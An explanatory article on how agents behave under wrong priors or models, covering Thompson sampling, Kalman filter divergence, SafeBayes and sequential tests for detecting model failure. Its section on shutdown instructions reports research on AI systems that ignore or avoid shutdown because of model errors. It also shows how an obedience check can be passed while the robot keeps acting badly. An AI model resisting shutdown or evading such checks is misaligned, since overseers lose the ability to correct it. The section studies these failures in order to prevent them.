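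### Acting on a wrong prior for a limited time

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) studied how much a wrong prior can hurt performance within a fixed number of steps, H. They give the example of a news site that may get only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves.

Their main example is Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among actions with unknown average rewards. At each step the agent draws one possible set of average rewards at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that set were true. Let ε be the total variation distance between the agent's prior and the correct one, and B the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. An agent with the wrong prior then earns at most

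2 × H² × ε × B

less, on average, than the same agent would earn with the correct prior.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. Given the same history, their probabilities of choosing any action differ by no more than their posteriors do. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the distance between the posteriors is at most 2ε when averaged over the histories an agent with the correct prior would see, though it can be much larger in a particular history. Over H steps, the total variation distance between the agents' whole histories is therefore at most 2Hε. A difference in history can reduce reward by at most B at each step, or HB in total, and multiplying HB by 2Hε gives the bound.

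With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2 after 10 steps, when the largest possible loss is 10. It is 8 out of 20 after 20 steps, and 50 out of 50 after 50 steps. Because no agent can lose more than B per step, the bound stops being informative after 1/(2ε) steps. That doesn't mean the agent should drop the prior at step 50, since in many problems its own data will have corrected much of the error by then.

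The bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed pairs of priors for which the loss is close to H²ε/2, a quarter of the upper limit, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their construction needs an ε far below 1/H and many more actions than steps, so the agent can't try every action and has little chance to discover what its prior got wrong. A robot choosing between two gaits a thousand times has a far better chance, because it can try both repeatedly.

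An agent facing a single task doesn't know ε, just as it doesn't know δ, but an agent facing many similar tasks can estimate the correct prior from the earlier ones. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks with six actions and ten steps each, where the rewards of some actions were strongly correlated. Agents that learned a prior from earlier tasks soon outperformed one that kept a wrong prior. After 5,000 tasks of exploration, an agent that had learned both the average rewards and their correlations did about as well as one given the correct prior. The performance of an agent that learned only the averages levelled off much lower. Learning a more accurate prior requires many more tasks, though, since halving ε takes four times as many under the paper's guarantees.

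A bad enough prior can also keep an agent from ever collecting the evidence against it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe actions that give a reward half the time and risky ones that may give a reward three quarters of the time. The agent will act for T periods, and its prior puts the probability that each risky action is that good at only 1/T². With one risky action and 1,000 periods, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of trying the action in each period, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever trying it. If the action is good, the agent almost certainly misses out on a quarter of a reward per period, on average, throughout.

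The merging theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that both agents see the same data, and this agent's prior affects which data it sees. The usual long-run guarantees for Thompson sampling avoid this problem by assuming a vague prior, which leads the agent to try every action often enough. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) warns against applying those guarantees to an agent whose prior is a pretrained sequence model. Its own bound includes a per-period term for the model's errors that does not shrink with time.

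### When the world keeps changing

So far the true friction has stayed the same, and every measurement has counted equally, however old. But friction can change as floors get dusty and rubber feet wear down. When it does, old measurements lose value along with the built-in model.

The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and NASA used to navigate the Apollo spacecraft. For a single drifting quantity, the filter keeps an estimate and a variance P that describes how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the true value changes by a random amount with variance q between measurements. Each new measurement leads to these steps:

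1. Compute the gain, K = P/(P + σ²).
2. Move the estimate by K times the difference between the measurement and the estimate.
3. Reduce the variance to (1 − K) × P.
4. Add q for the drift before the next measurement.

With no drift, P keeps shrinking, and the gain for the nth measurement is 1/(n₀ + n), which reproduces the prior-weight formula. With drift, P settles where each measurement removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds. That happens when K × P = q. The first step can be rearranged to P = K × σ²/(1 − K), and substituting this gives

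K²/(1 − K) = q/σ²

If the friction drifts by a standard deviation of 0.02 between measurements that each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance ratio q/σ² is 0.01 and K is about 0.095. The latest measurement then gets 9.5% of the weight, the one before it 8.6%, and earlier ones progressively less. The filter's memory is about 1/K, or ten measurements. If a built-in value starts with the weight of 16 measurements, its share of the estimate falls to half after about nine measurements and to a tenth after about 25, compared with 16 and 144 without drift.

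The drift also limits how accurate the robot can become by measuring. In this example, its standard error settles at about 0.06, slightly worse than the standard deviation of 0.05 that the designers' original figure had.

Economists first treated this kind of gain as an assumption. According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, Milton Friedman proposed in 1956 that people forecast their income by weighting past years in this declining pattern, and argued informally that this was plausible. In 1960, John Muth showed that such a forecast is the best possible one when income drifts and also has temporary noise, with K set by the ratio of the two variances. Anyone who can measure those variances can therefore calculate how quickly the weights on past years should decline.

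### Filter divergence

A wrong value for q can be worse than a wrong starting value. Suppose the designers set q to zero because they think the floor never changes. After 144 measurements, the gain falls to about 0.006. Someone then spills water, and friction drops by 0.2. Unless a separate test detects the sudden change, the next ten measurements lower the estimate by only 0.012 on average. With a gain of 0.095, they would have lowered it by 0.126.

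Engineers call the severe form of this problem filter divergence. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of methods for combining forecasts with observations, defines it as an estimate that drifts far from the truth and can't get back. This often happens because the filter repeatedly underestimates its own error. Each underestimate lowers the gain, so the filter gives less weight to the measurements that could expose the error. Chaotic systems such as the weather offer some protection, because small uncertainties in them grow between measurements, which raises the gain again. This growth isn't guaranteed in a stable system.

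NASA had met the problem in orbit calculations by 1969, when Jazwinski's *Adaptive filtering* addressed it with filters that adapt. Another remedy is to raise q, the assumed drift, so that the gain can't fall too far. Fitzgerald's *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (1971) showed that under some conditions the errors can grow without limit, and that raising q may or may not correct this.

A single precise measurement can also make a filter overconfident. Most real filters treat curved relationships as straight lines near the current estimate, which adds an error that they leave out of P. Suppose a spacecraft's position is uncertain by 100 metres and a sensor accurate to 1 metre takes a reading. The filter then reports an uncertainty of about 1 metre, even if the straight-line approximation has left its estimate 5 metres off, so it gives later readings too little weight. *Mitigating Overconfidence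 in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) explains that a better sensor can therefore make the estimate worse. It proposes reassessing the uncertainty after each update, which cut errors more than tenfold in several applications with precise sensors.

NASA's older remedy is underweighting, which reduces the gain when the estimate is very uncertain and the sensor very precise. The filter gives the first readings less weight, so P shrinks more slowly and later readings can still change the estimate. NASA flew this method on the Space Shuttle, an Orion test flight and Artemis I, according to *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025). Carpenter and D'Souza call it ad hoc, and engineers originally settled on its form by trial and error. So even in a field with exact formulas for the gain, designers partly choose the limit on trust.

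Carpenter and D'Souza also recommend two ways to recover if the filter fails anyway. Operators should be able to raise the gain again by resetting the filter's stated uncertainty without changing its estimate. The spacecraft should also carry a backup trajectory, computed from the starting position and never adjusted by measurements, so that the filter can restart from it.

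## What goes wrong when the built-in model cannot represent the truth?

The robot in the last section could start with the wrong friction value and still reach the right one because its hypotheses included every possible value. When the hypotheses don't include the truth, more evidence only makes the agent more confident in the nearest hypothesis, as with the robot that considered success rates of 90% and 50% but not the true 70%.

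### The nearest wrong answer

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an agent's built-in model allows only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 40% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. The agent starts out thinking them equally likely. A head is twice as likely from the 80% coin, so each head halves the odds in favour of the 40% coin. A tail is three times as likely from the 40% coin, so each tail triples them. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the 40% coin are

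3^t / 2^h

An average run of 200 tosses has 120 heads and 80 tails, which gives odds of about 110 to one in favor of the 40% coin. On average, each toss adds 0.4 × ln 3 − 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.024, to the natural log of those odds. This is the difference between the two coins' KL divergences from the truth, 0.105 for the 80% coin and 0.081 for the 40% coin.

The odds therefore grow exponentially with the number of tosses, and a prior that favours the other coin only delays this. An agent that began 99% sure of the 80% coin would need about 195 extra tosses. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses nearest the truth.

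Learning makes this agent's predictions worse. Before the first toss, it averages the two coins' probabilities of heads and correctly predicts 60%. Once it is sure that it has the 40% coin, it predicts 40%.

The odds of 110 to one describe an average run, but individual runs vary widely. With 127 heads instead of 120, the odds are about 2,500 to one in favour of the 80% coin. After 200 tosses, the agent favours that coin in about 36% of runs, compared with about one run in a billion if the real coin landed heads 40% of the time. With the real rate at 60%, the agent needs about 7,500 tosses before its chance of favouring the 80% coin, the farther of the two, falls to 1%.

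Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give a more extreme example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. The real coin is fair, but the agent considers only coins with a 20% or 80% chance of heads. Both are equally far from the truth, so the agent has no good reason to prefer either. But every head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% coin by four, and every tail divides them by four. After 400 tosses, the odds exceed 1,000 to one for one coin or the other in about 80% of runs. As the tosses continue, the agent can switch from being sure of one coin to being sure of the other. Berk also found that the posterior need not converge when several hypotheses are equally near the truth.

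When several hypotheses in a continuous range are tied for closest to the truth, it can be possible to predict which the posterior will favor. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that the posterior then concentrates on the simplest and most robust of them. For example, a hypothesis that can be varied in some direction without getting farther from the truth receives more weight than one that can't.

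### When even this convergence is guaranteed

With two coins, the law of large numbers is enough to prove that the nearer one wins. A model with infinitely many hypotheses needs stronger conditions, because some bad hypothesis may always happen to fit the data well. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved convergence to the nearest hypothesis under these main conditions:

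- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The nearest hypothesis has a finite KL divergence from the truth, so it doesn't rule out anything that actually happens.
- The prior gives enough probability to hypotheses that are almost as near as the nearest one.
- The model isn't too rich. It must be possible to sort the other hypotheses into a limited number of groups, each of which the data can tell apart from the nearest hypothesis.

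The last condition also requires the data to rule out every mixture of the hypotheses in a group, even mixtures that are not in the model. The agent made such a mixture when it averaged its two coins to predict 60%, which was better than either coin's prediction.

Some wrong assumptions are harmless under this theory. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an agent fitting a curve can assume normally distributed errors and still find the right curve when the errors have another distribution. But an agent whose actions affect what it observes does not meet the first condition, and its choices may keep it from discovering that its model is wrong.

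### A regression that gets worse with more data

In the journal version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested Bayesian inference on one of the most common tasks in statistics, fitting a curve to noisy points. In their simplest experiment, the true curve was the flat line y = 0. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to zero plus noise. On tails, they placed the point at (0, 0), with no noise.

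The built-in model allowed polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50 and gave substantial prior probability to the flat line. It was wrong only in assuming that the noise was equally large everywhere. The flat line, with a noise variance halfway between zero and the real variance of the noisy points, was still the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. An agent that settled on the flat line would have predicted y as well as possible.

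As data came in, the posterior shifted to polynomials of higher and higher degree. After 100 points, the fitted curve swung well away from zero, even though about half of the points lay exactly on the true line.

The main experiment replaced the polynomials with up to 50 separate input variables, only four of which affected y. Averaged over 30 runs, the squared error was about three times that of the nearest hypothesis until roughly the hundredth data point. The posterior was also overconfident, implying smaller errors than it made. It recovered with much more data, but took longer when allowed 100 variables instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with an unlimited number, though they have not proved this. When they made the noise equal everywhere, the same method did very well with either number of variables.

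Grünwald and van Ommen call their setup "evilly chosen", and the overfitting was less severe when the easy points also had a little noise. But they cite work by Rianne de Heide that found the same overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in London air pollution data. Several standard alternatives to Bayesian model selection, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with the simulated data.

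### How easy points do the damage

Points lying exactly on the right line lead the agent away from it because they lower its estimate of the noise. If a prediction is exactly right, halving the assumed standard deviation doubles the probability density at that point, so fifty easy points strongly favour hypotheses with little noise. But a flat line with little noise fits the other fifty points badly, so the hypotheses that gain most are complicated curves that pass close to those points.

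A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Take 50 noisy points and add 45 useless terms to the curve. By chance alone, these terms remove about 90% of the squared error. If each hypothesis uses its best-fitting noise level, the log-likelihood rises by

(N/2) × ln(10)

where N is the total number of points. Bayesian inference also penalises extra terms, by roughly half the natural logarithm of N for each one.

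| Data | Gain in log-likelihood | Penalty for 45 terms | Favoured curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 noisy points | 58 | 88 | Simple |
| The same points plus 50 easy ones | 115 | 104 | Complicated |

The easy points contain almost no information about the curve's shape, but the agent treats them as ordinary noisy points that happened to fit perfectly. They double the apparent evidence for overfitting, while the penalty hardly rises.

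Averaging over many complicated curves also lets the agent predict noise that varies with x, which none of its hypotheses can represent. The curves agree near x = 0, where half the data lies, and disagree elsewhere, so their average prediction is narrow at zero and wider on either side, which resembles the real noise. As with the two coins, a mixture of wrong hypotheses can be closer to the truth than the best single hypothesis.

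Grünwald and van Ommen call the result hypercompression, meaning that the mixture assigns the data a higher probability than the nearest hypothesis does. By about the ninetieth point in one run, the mixture had a lead that would have had a probability below e^−30, or about one in ten trillion, if the model and prior had been right. The agent does very well as measured by the probability it gives to the data, even though its curve is wrong nearly everywhere except at zero.

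### Tempering and SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

An exponent of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and an exponent of 0 stops the agent from learning at all. With an exponent of 0.4, 100 observations count as 40. In the friction example, a built-in value with a prior weight of 16 would then keep at least half the weight for the first 40 measurements instead of the first 16.

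It isn't obvious why learning more slowly should lead to a better answer. The proof replaces each hypothesis with an imaginary one, whose probability density is

true density × (density under this hypothesis / density under the nearest hypothesis)^η

For the nearest hypothesis, the fraction equals 1 and only the true density remains, so the imaginary model contains the truth. If η is below a critical value, each of the other densities adds up to no more than 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. Applying ordinary Bayes' rule to the imaginary model then gives exactly the tempered posterior. The true density and the density under the nearest hypothesis are the same for every hypothesis, so they cancel out, and the posterior can be computed without knowing the true density. The usual convergence theorems for correct models apply, and the posterior settles on the nearest hypothesis.

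For the 40% and 80% coins, the critical value is only about 0.06. With that exponent, an average run takes about 3,300 tosses instead of 200 to reach odds of 110 to one, and by then the agent favours the nearer coin in about 94% of runs instead of 64%. Tempering makes the agent's confidence about which coin is nearer more reasonable, but it doesn't add the missing 60% coin, and the agent still ends up predicting 40%. In a supplement to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that tempering can't solve every problem caused by a wrong model.

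The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so the agent has to estimate a suitable exponent from data. The SafeBayes procedure does this as follows:

1. Choose a range of exponents. The main experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each exponent, go through the data in order. Before each point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points.
3. Draw a single hypothesis from that posterior and measure how badly it predicts the next point, using the negative logarithm of the probability it gives. Average this loss over all possible draws.
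4. Add up the losses and choose the exponent with the smallest total.

The third step distinguishes SafeBayes from ordinary Bayesian methods, which would score the average prediction of all the hypotheses. Hypercompression makes that average look good, and Grünwald and van Ommen found that these methods therefore choose exponents near 1 and fail. Scoring one hypothesis at a time gives a low loss only if most of the posterior is on hypotheses that predict well on their own.

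In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an exponent of about 0.4 after 100 points, and its curve stayed close to the true line. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points to reach a given accuracy as it did when the model was correct. This is about as good as we could expect, since half the points carried little information.

When the model was correct, SafeBayes was slightly less accurate than ordinary Bayesian inference in the main experiment but more accurate in another that always included all 50 variables. It did better there because the true effects were much smaller than the prior implied. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the true effects from the prior, SafeBayes still usually set the exponent to a half or a quarter, but it lost little accuracy.

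SafeBayes therefore uses measured prediction errors to set a limit on how fast the evidence should outweigh the prior. The designer still chooses the hypotheses and the measure of error. Other ways to weaken a prior or a likelihood require different choices.

### Robots that misunderstand their owners' orders

A built-in model can also leave out something about people. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person knows how much weight to give each feature of an action, such as its speed or cost, but sometimes gives a bad order. The robot estimates these weights from past orders and takes the action that looks best.

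A robot whose model omits a feature that matters obeys a person less often than it should, and it can do worse than a robot that always obeys. With a correct model, it would do at least as well on average as the obedient robot, because it could recognise some of the person's mistakes.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a route of 5, 10 or 15 minutes. Its owner orders the 10-minute route because the other two have stairs, but the robot's model includes only journey time. Under that model, the 5-minute route is best if the owner prefers short journeys, and the 15-minute route is best if the owner prefers long ones. The 10-minute route is never best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake, however often the owner repeats it.

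In simulations, robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the right model, and still did better than blindly obedient robots. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model. That advice doesn't carry over to Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, where extra variables made matters worse. They could not represent the uneven noise that the model had left out.

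Milli and colleagues also found that a wrong assumption about how often people make mistakes is sometimes harmless. A robot that uses only the likelihood acts the same whatever error rate it assumes, because changing the rate multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number and leaves its ranking of actions unchanged. A fully Bayesian robot's actions can change, because the assumed rate affects how heavily it weighs orders against its prior.

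### Ignoring a shutdown instruction

An order to shut down is the most serious order a robot could misunderstand. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI system that is uncertain about human preferences can have a reason to obey such an order, because the order is evidence that continuing would be harmful. They used cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which an AI system tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn.

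Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that this incentive can disappear if the system's model of those preferences contains an error. In his example, the person has one of two equally likely sets of preferences, and the system doesn't know which. It can take a risky action, take a safe one or shut down. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the formula for the risky action's value.

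| Person's preferences | True value of risky action | Value with the sign error | Safe action | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second set | −50 | 54 | 1 | 0 |

With the error, the risky action looks best under both sets of preferences. The system assumes that people usually give the best order but occasionally choose at random, so it treats an order to shut down as a random mistake. It calculates that this mistake is equally likely under both sets, so it learns nothing from the order and carries on.

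The error and the second set of preferences occur together 5% of the time, and the person then loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever instructions they give. Carey chose these numbers to make the point, so they aren't an estimate of how often real systems would fail this way.

If the programmers instead hard-code the system to stop when told, the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system disobeys, which raises the average result to 0.9. But this works only if the system can't avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works. If the faulty system can avoid that situation, it will, because it expects a shutdown to prevent something valuable.

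Carey also examined two ways of changing the system's rewards. A large reward for shutting down leads even a correctly programmed system to switch itself off. A reward equal to what the system would expect from continuing works if avoiding the button slightly disadvantages the system, but fails if avoiding it slightly benefits the system. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. He leaves open how to ensure the system has no incentive to disable the module.

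The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this kind of disobedience is desirable. Milli and colleagues value a robot's ability to overrule a mistaken order, while Carey is concerned about cases where the robot is mistaken. A shutdown button is meant for those cases, so it should work even when the robot's model is wrong. *Human Control* (2023) later proved that a CIRL agent will stop whenever an attentive person would want it to if four conditions hold, including that the agent knows everything the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

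Milli and colleagues had proposed their own safeguard, in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulations). For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if its model had been given only that order. With the right model, it should nearly always have obeyed, so if the rate is much lower, the robot keeps obeying permanently. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the check, and it did no worse when no features were missing.

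Carey describes an error that the check would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad version. During the trial, the person keeps ordering the good one. The robot records perfect predictions, passes the check and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every later instruction to do so.

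## How can an agent tell that its model is failing?

During its trial, the robot in the last section compared its model with the orders it actually received. An agent needs some comparison like this because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses the agent already has.

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example in which three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the third looks almost certain. If a fourth model that nobody had thought of is then added, and it is a thousand times as probable, given the data, as the other three together, the third model's probability drops to about 0.001. Nothing in the first calculation showed that a much more probable model was missing.

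Adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would have to estimate how probable the data are if every hypothesis it can state is false. Gelman and Shalizi point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that including such a hypothesis would generally change the probabilities of the other hypotheses a great deal.

### Comparing the data with the forecast

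In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), Box proposes testing a model by using it to forecast the data. Before the data arrive, the model and its prior give a probability to every possible result. Once the result is known, the agent adds up the probabilities of all results that were no more likely than the one that occurred. A small total is a reason to doubt the model. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check.

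In Box's example, the prior for a success rate has a mean of 20% and the weight of 20 attempts, and an experimenter makes ten attempts. Three successes give a total of 0.42, which is unremarkable, while eight give 0.0013.

An agent that looked only at the posterior would miss the problem. After eight successes in ten trials, the posterior mean is 40%, far from both the 20% in the prior and the 80% in the data. An agent that had expected 40%, with the same prior weight of 20, and then saw four successes in ten would have exactly the same posterior, even though its forecast matched the data.

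A predictive check needs no rival model, so it can show that something is wrong before anyone knows what. Gelman and Shalizi give an example from research on income and voting. The first model assumed that income affected voting the same way in every US state. Graphs of the survey answers beside the model's curves showed that the effect varied, and a better model estimated a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi than in Connecticut.

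### A bad prior or a bad model

A low total doesn't show whether the prior is misspecified or the model leaves out the truth. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) uses the term prior-data conflict for the case where only the prior is misspecified, and tests for it separately.

An agent can test its model by dividing the information in its data into two parts. If attempts are independent and have a fixed success rate, the number of successes contains all the information about that rate. The order of successes and failures adds nothing, so an unusual order is evidence against the model itself. For example, if a robot succeeds five times in a row and then fails five times in a row, the total may fit the prior well. But only 2 of the 252 possible orders separate successes from failures completely, which suggests that the success rate changed partway through.

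If the order looks normal, the agent applies Box's check to the number of successes. Evans and Moshonov use a prior with a mean of 20% and the weight of 25 attempts. One success in ten attempts gives a total of 0.74. The total falls to about 0.0001 with nine successes, so in that case the prior and the data conflict.

The agent can then check whether the conflict matters by comparing its estimate with the one it would get from a flat prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely. After nine successes in ten attempts, the most probable rate is 39% under the original prior and 90% under the flat one. If nine in ten later attempts also succeed, the two estimates come within five percentage points of each other after about 311 attempts. The prior and the data determine this limit once the designer has chosen the tolerance, which here is five points.

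A flat prior can never fail this test, because it assigns the same probability to every possible number of successes. The vaguer a built-in model is, the harder it is to detect its failure.

### A test that can run for ever

Ordinary statistical tests work poorly for an agent that checks its model continuously. If the agent repeats a test with a 1% false-alarm rate after every observation, it will eventually reject even a correct model.

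A sequential test avoids this. Suppose the built-in model gives an action an 80% chance of success, and the designer worries that the true figure is 50%. The test has three steps:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each attempt, multiply the score by the probability of the result under the alternative, divided by its probability under the built-in model. A success multiplies it by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a failure by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.
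3. Reject the built-in model if the score reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that the designer will accept. With α = 0.01, the threshold is 100.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) interprets such a score as the money of a gambler who bets against the model. If the model is right, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, will finish with at most 1 on average, whatever rule they use for stopping. If they stop on reaching 100, they can therefore reach it at most 1% of the time. This result is Ville's inequality, published in 1939. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the agent runs.

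To find how long a real failure takes to detect, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the true rate is 50%, each attempt adds on average 0.5 × ln 0.625 + 0.5 × ln 2.5, or about 0.223. This is the KL divergence between the truth and the built-in model. The sum has to reach ln 100, or 4.605, so

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / KL divergence = 4.605 / 0.223 ≈ 21 attempts

If the true rate and the test's alternative are both 70%, the KL divergence is only 0.028 and the delay is about 163 attempts. The actual average delays are slightly longer because the last multiplication can carry the score past the threshold.

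*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that, for independent observations, no test can have a shorter average delay than this formula gives if it keeps false alarms below α and is certain to detect the failure eventually. Cutting α from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the delay, so the designer's choice of α matters much less than the size of the model's error.

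### Betting on the wrong alternative

The calculation assumed that the designer had guessed the true rate. In general, the logarithm of the score changes at each attempt by an average of

KL(truth, built-in model) − KL(truth, alternative)

The score therefore tends to grow only if the alternative is closer to the truth than the built-in model. With an alternative of 50% and a true rate of 70%, the average change is 0.028 − 0.082, or −0.054. Even though the model is wrong, the score tends to shrink and has less than a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 100.

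A designer who is unsure which alternative to use can split the starting stake among several and add up their scores. With half the stake on each of two alternatives, the total is at least half of what the better one would have scored with the whole stake.

| Alternative | Delay if the true rate is 50% | Delay if the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 attempts | Usually no alarm |
| 70% | 34 attempts | 163 attempts |
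| Half the stake on each | About 24 attempts | About 188 attempts |

Even the divided stake would be useless if the true rate were 90%, because both alternatives are on the wrong side of 80%.

The choice is harder for an agent that moves through many situations. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for models that give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. A model learned from limited data is almost certainly a little wrong, so the designer would learn nothing new by testing its exact figures. With a range, the monitor may place only bets that wouldn't profit on average under any probability in the range. They prove that, in their setting, for any monitor that keeps false alarms below α, some betting monitor raises the alarm at least as early.

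In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. The model gives every move a 65–85% chance of going the intended way. It leaves out a wind that makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%. The table gives the average time to an alarm for an agent that chooses left 90% of the time, with α at 5%.

| What the monitor bets with | Steps to alarm |
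|---|---|
| The real effect of the wind, known in advance | 130 |
| The model's forecast and the agent's positions before and after the move | 350 |
| Only the probabilities in the model's forecast | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and action | 2,100 |

The slowest monitor has to learn about the same wind again in every cell. The one that uses only forecast probabilities can't detect the wind at all if the agent goes left and right equally often. Outcomes that the model puts at 25% then do happen 25% of the time overall, because too many slips in one direction offset too few in the other. Since a model's forecasts can be right on average while every one of them is wrong, the designer has to guess what kind of error to look for.

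### When a good model goes bad

The test takes longer to detect a failure if the model is right at first and fails later. Suppose the success rate stays at 80% for 1,000 attempts and then falls to 50%. By then the score of a bet on 50% is so low that it takes about 880 more attempts to reach 100, instead of 21.

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page introduced a solution, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. Whenever the score falls below 1, the test resets it to 1, so a long good record no longer delays the alarm. But each reset raises the score without a winning bet, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and a false alarm will eventually occur. The designer can only choose how rare false alarms should be. In this table, the test's bets use the correct new rate.

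| Threshold | Average run before a false alarm | Delay after a fall to 50% | Delay after a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | At least 100 attempts | 21 | 163 |
| 10,000 | At least 10,000 attempts | 41 | 327 |
| 1,000,000 | At least 1,000,000 attempts | 62 | 490 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds about 21 attempts to the delay for the large change and about 163 for the small one.

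*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), by Ryan Adams and David MacKay, describes a method in which the agent keeps a probability for each possible number of observations since the last change. With each new observation, the true count either grows by one or returns to zero, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to the counts whose data best predicted that observation. The designer has to specify how often changes happen. If they happen once in 1,000 attempts and the agent knows that a change would mean a 50% success rate, it will consider a real change more probable than not within about 31 attempts on average. The designer might get the frequency of changes from maintenance records, but without them it is another assumption. A Kalman filter with a steady gain works better for gradual drift.

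*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies change detection to agents built on language models, whose runs can go wrong at any step. Its monitor learns from successful runs what normally comes next, then adds up its prediction errors on later runs. It keeps separate totals for the meaning of the agent's output, the agent's uncertainty and its actions, and the largest total triggers the alarm. Only 4 of the 43 or more numbers describing each step measure uncertainty, so averaging all the numbers together would dilute a change in uncertainty.

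### What to believe after a rejection

These tests can discredit a model without supplying a better one. In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012), the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule for what to do then. His agent has a list of possible priors, a weight for each, and a threshold ε. It starts with the prior that has the largest weight. When an event occurs, the agent checks the probability that its current prior gave to the event. If the probability was above ε, the agent updates that prior by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, it multiplies the weight of each prior on the list by the probability that the prior gave to the event, adopts the prior with the largest result, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

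Ortoleva proved that an agent follows this rule exactly when its choices satisfy certain axioms. The main axiom relaxes the standard requirement that, when an agent receives information it had planned for, it stick to that plan. When ε is zero, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian that can also respond to events it thought impossible, which Bayes' rule doesn't cover.

Suppose that under one prior, with a weight of 90%, an action succeeds 80% of the time. Under another, with a weight of 10%, it succeeds 50% of the time, and ε is 1%. The agent then succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts. That exact sequence of results has a probability of about 1 in 90 million under the first prior and about 1 in a million under the second. Multiplied by the weights, these probabilities favor the second prior by almost ten to one, so the agent switches to it.

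A sequence with 16 successes in 20 trials, the number the first prior predicts, also has a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. That is below the threshold too, although the agent then compares the priors and keeps the one it had. Any long record is improbable when described in full detail, so the meaning of ε depends on how finely the designer describes events. Box's check avoids this by comparing a result with the other results that could have happened. Ortoleva's axioms don't specify ε either, and the new prior has to come from the list, so the agent still can't adopt Box's unimagined fourth model.

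### Surprise about the sensor or about the world

All these tests treat the observations as correct. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues instead use a world model to reject observations. They worked mainly with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and practises inside it. They measured surprise as the KL divergence between the model's estimate of the current state with the sensor data and its prediction without that data. In simulated driving and navigation, surprise rose as they added noise to the sensors.

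An agent with several sensors looks for the combination that produces the least surprise and ignores the other sensors. A missing sensor is itself surprising, so the agent first has to train with sensors missing at random. An agent with one camera compares each image with the world model's reconstruction of it. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent tries to clean up the image. If that fails, it discards the image and relies on its own predictions.

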